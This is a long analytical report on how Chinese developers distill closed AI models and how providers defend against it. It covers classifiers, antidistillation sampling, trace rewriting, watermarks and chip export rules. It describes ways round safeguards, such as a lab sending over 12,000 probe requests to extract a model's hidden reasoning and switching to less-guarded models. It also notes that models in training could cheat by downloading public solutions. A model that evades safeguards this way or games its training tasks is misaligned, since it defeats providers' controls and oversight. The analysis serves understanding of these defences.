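Anthropic, like almost everyone who has tested these defences, measured its students immediately after fine-tuning. A serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mostly by Oxford researchers, found that this further training largely erased the disadvantage of summaries. The researchers found the same with an open teacher, whose full traces they could read. Students trained on either summaries or full traces did clearly better than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation.

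The reason is that a model needs only one successful attempt at a problem to start learning from it. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

Suppose that the student has a p = 0.1 per cent chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, it will solve only about 1.6 per cent of them. If full traces raise p to 10 per cent, it will solve 81 per cent. A defence that cuts p to 5 per cent halves the student's score after fine-tuning, but the student can still solve 56 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts. Each success raises p further, so the student may soon catch up. To prevent this, a defence would have to keep p close to zero.

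These experiments used only mathematical tasks, and no student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters. The closed teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, so the results do not cover Fable or the summaries of its remarks between actions. The researchers expect similar results for coding agents but have not tested this. An agent's remarks might be harder to replace than the steps of a school mathematics problem, because they depend on what the agent found in particular files.

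Still, the result weakens the case that summaries would slow the best open models. Summaries hurt a developer most when it can afford fine-tuning but not much reinforcement learning, which is more true of a university or a small start-up than of Alibaba or Moonshot.

### Blocking requests for training data

Providers can also refuse requests that look like attempts to collect training data, which they detect using separate AI models as classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built classifiers that could recognise prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. It strengthened these classifiers when it launched Fable 5. If Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

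Fable 5 also has a milder response. Anthropic said at launch that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer queries on some topics. The company's technical documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), indicates that suspected distillation triggers the same visible switch. The switch leaves distillers with a weaker teacher but still gives some help to customers the classifier flags by mistake.

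Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95 per cent of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data ran entirely on Fable, so up to one session in 20 may have included an answer from the weaker model. This figure covers all of Fable's classifiers, including those for hacking and biology, so distillation accounts for only part of it. Anthropic's February and September reports do not give an error rate for the distillation classifiers alone. The company expected its safeguards to block some harmless requests at first.

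Professional model testers had more trouble than most users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 per cent. Some of this may have happened because large tests resemble distillation campaigns, but the classifiers for hacking and biology may have caused many of the refusals.

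Distillers can also keep trying after a classifier blocks them. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find which would produce its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A classifier that stopped 99.9 per cent of those requests would still have let about 12 through, and a distiller can reuse a prompt that works until the provider notices. The percentage of attempts a classifier blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much data it protects.

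Classifiers work better when the provider is willing to refuse a whole subject. But according to Anthropic, when Z.ai gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable, its employees chose Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's model because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. Anthropic protected Fable, but Z.ai could still get the skills from other models. A provider also cannot refuse all ordinary programming requests, because many of its customers are paying for that help.

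### Should a provider tell the user?

A visible refusal helps a distiller learn which prompts to change. Secretly giving worse answers avoids this, but an honest customer who triggers the measure by mistake won't know why the answer is poor. Anthropic tried the hidden approach with Fable 5 for a different category of request, where it suspected that someone was using the model to develop a frontier language model. It could reduce the quality of the answers by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations, and it didn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

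The reaction was hostile even though the restriction affected so few customers. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the secret restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison reported, and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 as well. The damage went beyond the affected 0.03 per cent, because any customer who got a poor answer could now wonder whether Anthropic had intended it.

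Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggested changing the answers sent to suspected distillers. This would be easier to defend if the provider had already linked an account to a campaign by other means, because it would then be deceiving someone who had probably lied to get access, rather than guessing a user's intent from one prompt. The Oxford-led researchers also favour judging related requests together, but they think providers can currently do so only after the fact.

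### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach is to let the user see the reasoning but choose its words so that a student model learns badly from them. The best-known version is *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University. A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, and often several tokens would serve a reader about equally well. The method shifts the choice towards the tokens that would do the most harm to a student model.

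The provider does not have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider measures the stand-in's loss, ℓ, on a set of problems with known solutions. A higher loss means that the stand-in is worse at predicting the correct solutions. The provider then computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which a small change to the stand-in's weights θ would raise the loss fastest.
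2. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and moves the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction. The second copy is now slightly worse at the task.
3. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the provider runs both copies on the text so far. For every possible next token v, it computes Δ(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ)] / ε. The score is positive if the worse copy finds the token more probable than the original does.
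4. The teacher draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λΔ(v) ),

where p_T(v) is the probability that the teacher itself gives to the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is 0, the teacher writes normally.

The score in step 3 estimates how much the stand-in's loss would rise if it trained on token v. One small training step moves the weights a distance η along ∇log p(v), which changes the loss by about η⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(v)⟩, where the brackets denote an inner product that is positive when the two directions broadly agree. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But an inner product is the same in either order, so this is also about how much log p(v) would change if the weights moved the same distance along ∇ℓ. Comparing the two copies estimates that change for all tokens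 at once.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70 per cent, "hence" 29 per cent and the irrelevant word "fibre" 1 per cent. If τ = 1 and λΔ is 0, 1 and 2 for the three words, their weights become 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.07. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Readers would not mind seeing "hence" instead of "so", but an irrelevant word at one step in 20 would soon bother them.

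In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. When the defence was strong enough to leave the teacher with 70 per cent accuracy, training on its traces made the student worse than it had been before. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent. The defence worked even though the student and the stand-in came from different model families, which matters because a provider cannot know which model a distiller will train.

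The table shows how the text changed as the defence became stronger, describing one published sample trace at each of three strengths.

| Strength (λ) | Teacher's accuracy | What the sample trace looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 82.0% | readable reasoning, followed by a stray reference to "Stingy Betty" |
| 0.0036 | 70.8% | repeats "fiber", says it can help only with XML-RPC requests, then solves the problem |
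| 0.0065 | 28.4% | long stretches of broken English and Chinese |

All three samples ended with the right answer, so a customer who saw only the answer would not mind the broken reasoning. But in that case the provider could hide the trace instead. The method is useful mainly when customers want to read the trace, and those customers would notice the damage. It also requires running the stand-in model twice for every token, and the provider has to choose in advance which skill to protect.

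### Students that fight back

Antidistillation sampling looks much weaker when the student's developer tries to counter it. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics questions. They considered the method only at strengths that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. In the original tests, when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20 per cent, the student's fell by about 40 per cent. But many of the altered traces contained repeated passages, and simply deleting these made the student better than before distillation at every strength.

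Libon and colleagues then let the distiller ask a question again when the teacher got it wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered nearly all of the normal benefit at the three weakest of five settings. Stronger settings required more queries, but an honest customer who needs a correct answer also has to ask again when the teacher is wrong. When the researchers gave the distiller as many queries as such a customer would need, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings too. The defence made everyone use more queries to get correct answers, without giving the provider much of an advantage over the distiller.

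Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested the defence on a half-billion-parameter student, at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent in relative terms. At the two lower strengths, the student did almost as well after reinforcement learning as one trained on normal traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation, so the altered traces were still useful for training. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's very poor performance at that strength. They thought that even a 10 per cent loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service.

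No major provider appears to use antidistillation sampling, and these results explain why. A company whose customers compare models on differences of a few benchmark points is unlikely to give up a tenth of its model's accuracy to set a competitor back by a few days of training.

### Editing traces after the teacher has written them

Later methods try to reduce the damage to customers by letting the teacher solve the problem normally, then editing the trace before the provider sends it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced a student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens had little effect, while a stronger version changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average in tests on school mathematics.

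Heavy edits are easier to notice, and a distiller can discard any trace that looks odd. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changes only the few passages that matter most to a student and tries to keep the rest coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for judging a defence by the fluency of its traces as well as by the teacher's accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would miss flaws like those in the sample that offered help with XML-RPC requests before solving the problem.

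*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) suggests showing the original traces to authorised users and edited ones to everyone else. Trusted customers would be unaffected, but the protection would depend on how well the provider kept distillers from getting authorised accounts.

It is too early to say whether any of these methods would survive an opponent that adapts. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers had tested trace rewriting, and most other defences of this kind, against a student that asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. *The Distillation Game*, an exception, found that such defences worked much less well against a student that gave more weight to the traces it learned most from. Similar defences in other fields have failed, including subtle changes to pictures meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. The defender has to commit to a method first,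 whereas a distiller can keep the text and spend years trying new ways to clean it.

Anthropic may have used one method of making outputs less useful for training. According to Libon and colleagues, a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a feature that adds made-up tools to the list the model receives. A student model trained on the resulting records might learn to call tools that do not exist. The feature does customers little harm if Claude ignores the fake tools, but a distiller who knows about it can delete them from the data.

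### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to a model's text on purpose. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours the half labelled "green". Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text of N tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is

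z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4).

Unmarked text should give a value near 0. A value of 5 or more would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

A student that trains on marked text may pick up a faint version of the preference. If 51 per cent of its tokens were green, z would be only about 0.6 in a text of 1,000 tokens, which is too low to distinguish from chance. In 62,500 tokens, about the length of a short novel, z would reach 5. Anyone can make an open model write that much, so even a very weak mark could be detectable if it survived training.

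The main doubt is whether a watermark would survive. The Oxford-led researchers note that watermarks often break when someone rephrases the text, and distillers rewrite much of what they collect when cleaning it. Z.ai used Claude for much of this cleaning, which would presumably have put a Claude watermark back, but cleaning with another model would not. Watermarks are also weaker in mathematics and code, where often only one next token is correct. A provider can strengthen the mark by favouring green tokens more heavily, at the risk of giving customers worse answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) cites ReasMark, a watermark designed to survive distillation. Anthropic does not mention a watermark among the defences in its September report.

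Fingerprints are distinctive habits that a student model picks up from its teacher, such as a favourite phrase or a tendency to say that it is Claude. They do not make the provider's model worse for customers, because the provider does not have to change it. A planted fingerprint, such as the name of a tool that does not exist, would be better evidence of distillation as long as it stayed secret, because a student can also pick up natural habits from the web.

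Both techniques detect copying only after it has happened. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting image generators, points out that a provider cannot check for copying until the suspected model or its outputs appear. By then an open model may be on thousands of computers. Proof of copying could support sanctions or a lawsuit, but it would not make the model less capable.

A good watermark could still settle some factual disputes. If Anthropic had marked Fable's text differently from its Opus models' text, a test of Kimi K3 might have shown whether Moonshot trained it on Fable. An independent party would need to run the test, because if only the company held the key, nobody else could check its accusations, and publishing the key would help distillers remove the mark. The company could give the key to a trusted laboratory before the suspected model came out.

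## What can open developers learn from if closed models are shut to them?

Open developers have good substitutes for learning from closed models in mathematics, most programming and the everyday use of software tools. The substitutes are worse for expert science and for work that only a very capable judge can grade. Most of them also require computing power, which the leading Chinese developers lack. For now, many developers can instead switch to a closed model whose owner guards it less.

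### Moving to another closed provider

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models much harder to distill. Faisal (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* that Anthropic said in October that distillers were obtaining 90 to 99 per cent less data because of new classifiers and tighter access controls. OpenAI said in November that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from two GPT-6.2 models succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. OpenAI's figure covers only hidden reasoning, and a distiller can still learn from ordinary answers.

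Distillers responded by turning to Google. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported in December that many Chinese developers were rushing to extract abilities from the latest Gemini models. Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to two people cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). A week earlier, a person familiar with Moonshot had told Reuters that Google's and Meta's newest releases were attractive substitutes, Constantin reports. These sources are all anonymous, but the two news organisations' accounts agree. Faisal adds that the gains from Gemini have been limited so far.

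Distillers can choose which model to learn from, so restrictions on distillation are only as effective as those on the least protected strong model. Suppose three companies sell equally good models and two of them block 95 per cent of distillers' requests. The distillers will send all their requests to the third company and lose only the time it takes to adapt their prompts. If the first two raise their blocking rate to 99 per cent, nothing changes. If the third company's model is a month behind the others, the distillers lose about a month at most.

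Developers blocked by one closed model can also turn to an easier target from the same company. According to Anthropic, Z.ai was collecting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June, but went back to the older Opus 4.6 after Fable's safeguards blocked its attempt to learn hacking skills.

### Why a provider might not join in

Protecting a model costs its owner money and annoys some honest customers, while all closed firms share the benefit of slower open competitors. Suppose keeping distillers out is worth $100 million a year to each of three equally strong firms, but protection costs each firm $30 million a year and works only if all three take part. If two firms already protect their models, the third gains $70 million a year by joining them. If one of the others stays out, joining costs $30 million a year and achieves nothing. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the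 others to do, and the firms could end up with all their models protected or all unprotected.

Real firms also have private reasons to act alone. Distillers often pay with stolen cards, and a student model copies its teacher's particular strengths. These reasons may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls before Google did. Google now has more reason to follow, because the other firms' restrictions have driven distillers to Gemini.

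A company that doesn't join others in restricting distillation gains some revenue, but not much by the standards of a large company. Alibaba's three-month campaign to distill Claude would have cost roughly $38 million at full price. The more important benefit is probably a more convenient product, because users can read the model's reasoning and fewer of them are banned by mistake. A firm that earns its money from chips or cloud computing, or publishes open models itself, also loses little when open models catch up, so it may never join.

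If Google blocks distillation, distillers will move to the next-best provider. The barrier to open developers gets stronger with each strong provider that also blocks it, because the best model left to distill gets worse. Not every provider in the world needs to take part, because open developers can learn little from a closed model that is no better than the best open ones.

### Learning from open models

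A developer can avoid the dispute by using an open teacher whose licence allows distillation. Developers who intend to follow the rules have to check the licence. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for generating safety training data, lists licensing among the main difficulties. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises checking the licence of the model that generates the data as carefully as the licence of any human data it replaces.

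*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a strict version of this approach, used to build a small Tamil-language model. The developers let Claude, GPT and Gemini plan the work, write code and play the user in training conversations, but allowed only open models to write the replies that Agaram learned from. Even so, a late stage of training included two public datasets that other people had made with frontier models. One was a translation of Alpaca, the Stanford collection of answers from an OpenAI model. Closed models' outputs are hard to avoid completely once people have published them.

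*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a better idea of how capable a model trained with open teachers can be. Its developers, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 carry out tasks on live websites and kept 45,000 trajectories that Kimi rated as successful. They generated another 7 billion tokens from long programming sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their largest model, with 375 billion parameters, came first or second on most agentic and coding tests against four open models from around the same time, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use. These results are evidence that open teachers can bring a new developer close to the best open models. They are not evidence that open teachers can bring one close to the closed frontier, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 models when *K2-Horizon* appeared.

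The K2-Horizon team also found ways to produce examples that are better than the teacher's normal work. For long-document training data, it gave the teacher only a few short passages, about 2,000 tokens in total, and had it write and answer a question about them, which is easy with so little to read. The team then replaced the passages with the full documents in the training record. The student therefore saw a correct answer to a question on up to 512,000 tokens of text, although the teacher might have failed if it had read all of it.

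Such tricks help, but open teacher models help trailing developers more than leading ones. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the closed frontier and another open model is eight months behind. The trailing developer can learn a lot from the leading model, but the leading developer can learn from the trailing model only in fields where that model is stronger. Learning from open models may therefore hardly change the gap between the best open model and the best closed one.

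Open models can also pass on what their developers took from closed ones. If Moonshot and DeepSeek distilled Claude, as Anthropic says, K2-Horizon may have picked up some of Claude's habits from their models, its teachers, without its own developers sending Claude a request. New restrictions cannot undo this. The K2-Horizon team has published its models and 21.6 terabytes of training data, almost all under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so later developers can build on them. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

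### Tasks that a machine can check

DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a large model can learn to reason without a teacher's solutions if a program can check its answers. The training was cheap by the standards of large AI companies. DeepSeek reported using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which would cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the much more expensive pre-training of the base model, without which the method would not have worked.

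Developers have since extended the method to longer and messier tasks. The K2-Horizon team trained separate copies of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting what it doesn't know. Each copy acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, with several copies training at once. The team then merged the copies' weights in a few minutes, and the merged model kept most of each copy's gains.

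DeepSeek and Moonshot use specialists of this kind as teachers. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, DeepSeek fine-tunes an expert model for each field, improves it through reinforcement learning, and then trains a single student on all the experts. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by an outside reader of Moonshot's technical report, describes a similar process with nine experts. For the final step, on-policy distillation, DeepSeek minimises the "reverse KL divergence" between the student and the expert,

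KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the expert's. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the expert gives them 90 and 10 per cent. A student that gives each 50 per cent has a divergence of about 0.51. At 80 and 20 per cent the divergence is only 0.04, and it is zero when the two models agree. API customers do not receive the full set of probabilities, so for this stage a developer's own expert is more useful than Claude.

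DeepSeek's experts first learn from "high-quality, domain-specific data", some of which a closed model could have written. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large pipeline for synthesising agentic data, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The US agencies allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2, so a developer that generates its own data may still have relied on a closed model.

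A developer without a teacher also has to pay for its model's failures. If a model solves a task on a fraction p of its attempts, it needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's own report. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes

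2 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The table shows how much compute such a model would need to produce one successful solution to each of a million tasks. The attempt length and the number of tasks are invented. The last column compares that compute with the 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to pre-train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts per success | Operations for a million successes | Share of Qwen3-235B's pre-training |
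|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| 2% | 50 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 43% |

Learning without a teacher therefore takes little compute for tasks a model can nearly do already and a great deal for tasks it almost never solves. A sensible developer would start with easier tasks so that its model had improved before it reached the hard ones. But agentic tasks can easily take ten times as many tokens, and a teacher's solutions would let the student skip many of the failed attempts.

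### Human experts and records of human work

Human experts can teach skills that no available model has, but they are slow and expensive. Suppose an expert charges $50 an hour and takes two hours to write and check one worked solution. A thousand solutions, as many as s1 trained on, would cost $100,000. Ten thousand would cost $1 million, whereas 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173 in an experiment described earlier. Having experts write the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train its small student models would cost $80 million and take 800 experts a full year.

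These numbers suggest that experts' time is better spent writing tasks and marking schemes than writing examples in bulk. If a physicist spends two hours on a new problem with a checkable answer, the model can attempt it hundreds of times, whereas a finished solution gives it only one example to imitate. Developers can buy this work from specialist firms, though CNAS considers China's industry for expert-written data underdeveloped. Buyers also have to check for model-written work, because contractors paid per example have an incentive to generate them with ChatGPT.

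Open developers can already get some human expertise without hiring anyone. On code-sharing sites, programmers propose changes to software in "pull requests", which contain a solution to a real problem and often tests for that solution. The K2-Horizon team collected 2 million pull requests from 10,175 projects and turned them into programming tasks.

The team also used existing human solutions to correct its teacher models. A solver model works on the task, while an adviser model has access to the reference solution and some hidden tests. The adviser checks the solver's work before it is submitted. If something is wrong, the adviser gives a hint that does not reveal the answer, and the solver tries again. Only the accepted version goes into the training record. The student model learns from better work than the solver would have produced alone, because the adviser's hints draw on a solution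 that a programmer wrote years earlier.

Models can also cheat by copying public solutions. In the long programming sessions, the change the model had to make was already online, so downloading it would have been the easiest way to appear successful. The team deleted the later history from each project and blocked web searches and most other ways of fetching code. A model could still have written its own program to go online, but the team did not find this in the sessions it inspected.

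### Web text and saved exchanges

Model-written text is now common on the web, and developers collect it whether or not they want to. It costs them almost nothing, and no provider can take it back. But it is an unfocused source, because people publish the answers that interest them, usually without the model's reasoning, and rarely post a complete record of an agent's work on a long task.

Repeated training on such text can also make models' output less varied. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that generated text tends towards the most typical patterns, and that the problem gets worse when each generation of models learns from the last. To see why, suppose each generation estimates the spread of some feature, such as sentence length, from n examples written by the previous one. On average, the estimated variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time. With n = 100,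 it falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent of its original value, after 50 generations.

This loss of variety matters to a social scientist who wants a model to represent many kinds of people, but probably less to a developer who wants working code. Developers can also avoid it if they keep adding human text. K2-Horizon's pre-training data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text alongside ordinary web pages, and the resulting models compete with other open models.

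Saved exchanges with closed models are a better source, because a distiller can choose what to collect, or buy logs of real work from a reseller. But they go out of date. If open models trail closed ones by four months and both improve at the same rate, an open model will match today's best closed answers in about four months and then have little to gain from imitating them. Saved answers should stay useful longer in computer security, where open models are about seven months behind. The same is true if losing access slows open developers down, because catching up would then take longer.

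Questions stay useful longer than answers, because a developer can give an old question to a new teacher or let its own model attempt it. Xiaomi ran saved conversations from its MiMo service through Claude, and Anthropic says Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the programming environments its users had been working in. Once a developer has such an environment and a way to check the result, it can use the task for reinforcement learning without Claude. An old model may also remain useful for grading or cleaning data, as Z.ai's return to Opus 4.6 suggests, but only while the developer still has access to it, since saved exchanges cannot grade new attempts.

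### Which abilities are hard to replace?

How well a developer can manage without a closed teacher depends mostly on whether a machine can check the model's work and whether the model already succeeds at the task some of the time.

| Ability | Best substitute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and short programming problems | reinforcement learning | finding problems that are hard enough |
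| Ordinary software work and tool use | open teachers, pull requests with tests | cost of running long tasks |
| Computer security | exercises that a program can check | few early successes |
| Expert science | specialists who write problems and marking schemes | cost and scarcity of experts |
| Large projects, research and writing without a definite answer | the best open model as a grader | the grader may miss what is wrong |

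Open developers can replace closed models in training for security tasks more easily than the closed providers' strict safeguards might suggest, because a program can check whether a model has broken into a test system. Z.ai was already writing its own security exercises. Without closed models to solve and grade them, it could still use reinforcement learning, but it would have to pay for many failed attempts at first.

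Expert science is harder. *K2-Horizon* names it as the main weakness of the 375-billion-parameter model, which did poorly on two tests of difficult scientific questions despite reinforcement learning in scientific reasoning. Its size may be part of the reason, since several competing models were larger and could hold more knowledge. But few people can write new research-level problems, and there are also fewer automatic ways to check the solutions.

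Open developers will find closed models hardest to replace on tasks where judging the work takes almost as much ability as doing it. If the best open model cannot tell a good research plan from a plausible one, reinforcement learning with that model as the grader will reward plausible plans whether or not they are good. A closed model that was a few months ahead would catch some of these mistakes. This suggests that losing Claude's judgement will hurt open developers more than losing its solutions.

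### Why a chip shortage makes the loss worse

When a Chinese developer buys answers from Claude or Gemini, American data centres do the computing. If it loses that access, it has to generate more answers on its own chips or pay people to write them. An open teacher model is free to download, but running it still takes chips. The developer can pay another Chinese company to run the model, but that company may also be short of chips.

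Suppose replacing a closed teacher model's data takes 10 million chip-hours. A developer that can spare 10,000 chips will need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and one that can spare only 5,000 will need about twelve. Neither would have used its own chips to generate the data if it still had access to the teacher, so the same ban delays the developer with fewer chips twice as long.

Generating replacement data also takes chips away from other ways of improving models and from serving paying customers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that developers can improve a model either by making it larger and training it on more data, or by spending more computing power on reinforcement learning and on letting the finished model think for longer. According to Constantin, Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad. Since 19 November 2026, foreign data centres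 have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a certain amount of computing power.

Better engineering can make up for some of the loss. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much from the same computing power as Kimi K2's did. That is not far below the gain from distillation, which Epoch AI roughly guesses lets a developer get several times as much. But Moonshot would have wanted the engineering gains anyway, and it could have added to them by distilling a closed model.

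## Has the crackdown slowed open models, and how far could it widen the gap?

The crackdown on distillation has probably slowed at least two Chinese developers, but by early December 2026 it had not measurably widened the gap between open and closed models. The evidence for a slowdown comes from a handful of anonymous sources. New American limits on renting chips abroad could cause longer delays. If every strong closed provider blocked distillation, the gap might double to about nine months, though that figure depends heavily on one estimate by researchers at DeepSeek.

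### What Reuters reported

The most direct evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times. Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. It also reported trouble at Moonshot. The table lists the source of each claim and what that source would need to know to be right.

| Claim | People cited | What they would need to know |
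|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | two | Z.ai's schedule |
| Safeguards against distillation were part of the reason | one of the two | how fast the work would have gone with full access |
| American chip limits could delay GLM-5.5 to early 2027 or later | the same person | Z.ai's chip supply and how officials will apply the limits |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot's work | one | how fast the work would have gone with full access |
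| Moonshot's major releases could come every 12 months instead of every 6 | an unstated number | Moonshot's plans if it lost all its computing power abroad |

An insider can easily know that a company missed a date but may not know why. Someone at Z.ai might have seen the company lose its supply of Claude's answers and struggle to replace them. That person could be right that the safeguards delayed the company without knowing whether they delayed it by a week or two months. None of the reported remarks includes an estimate of the delay.

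Insiders may also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than their own engineering. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model underlying Z.ai's previous release, and that increase alone could cause delays.

The timing fits the claim about safeguards, though. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their defences since September. The two companies gave worse answers to suspicious requests or passed those requests to weaker models, and Chinese researchers suspected that the answers contained watermarks. A distiller facing such measures collects less data and spends more time checking it. If Z.ai meant to release GLM-5.5 in November, it probably planned much of the post-training for that autumn, and closed models' outputs are most useful during post-training.

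### The rule on rented chips

American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad. According to Cornelißen's summary of The Information's reporting, chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing limits on shipping chips. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims more specifically to make it harder for companies based in China and certain other countries to train advanced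 models on American chips. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it provides "significant" computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The threshold is therefore about

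12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

Training a flagship model on 760 H100s would be slow. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Pre-training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take these chips about 185 days. Kimi K3 uses almost five times as many parameters for each token, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 2.4 years.

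The limit covers "linked" data centres as a group if they share work over a network, Morrison Foerster explains. If Moonshot rented a few hundred chips at each of several sites and trained one model across them, the sites would probably count as linked. Constantin reports that Moonshot has tried to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies worldwide, so European data centres would also need licences unless they stayed below the threshold. Z.ai has another option because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

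The new rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some may have turned customers away early, and older chip controls had already left Z.ai with less computing power than its American competitors. But the new rule is mainly a reason to expect further delays.

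The forecast for Moonshot concerns only the rule, so it is not evidence that the crackdown on distillation works, although news reports often mention the two together. Moonshot's major releases would move from six months apart to at least twelve only if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027, a year after K3.

### What developers still released

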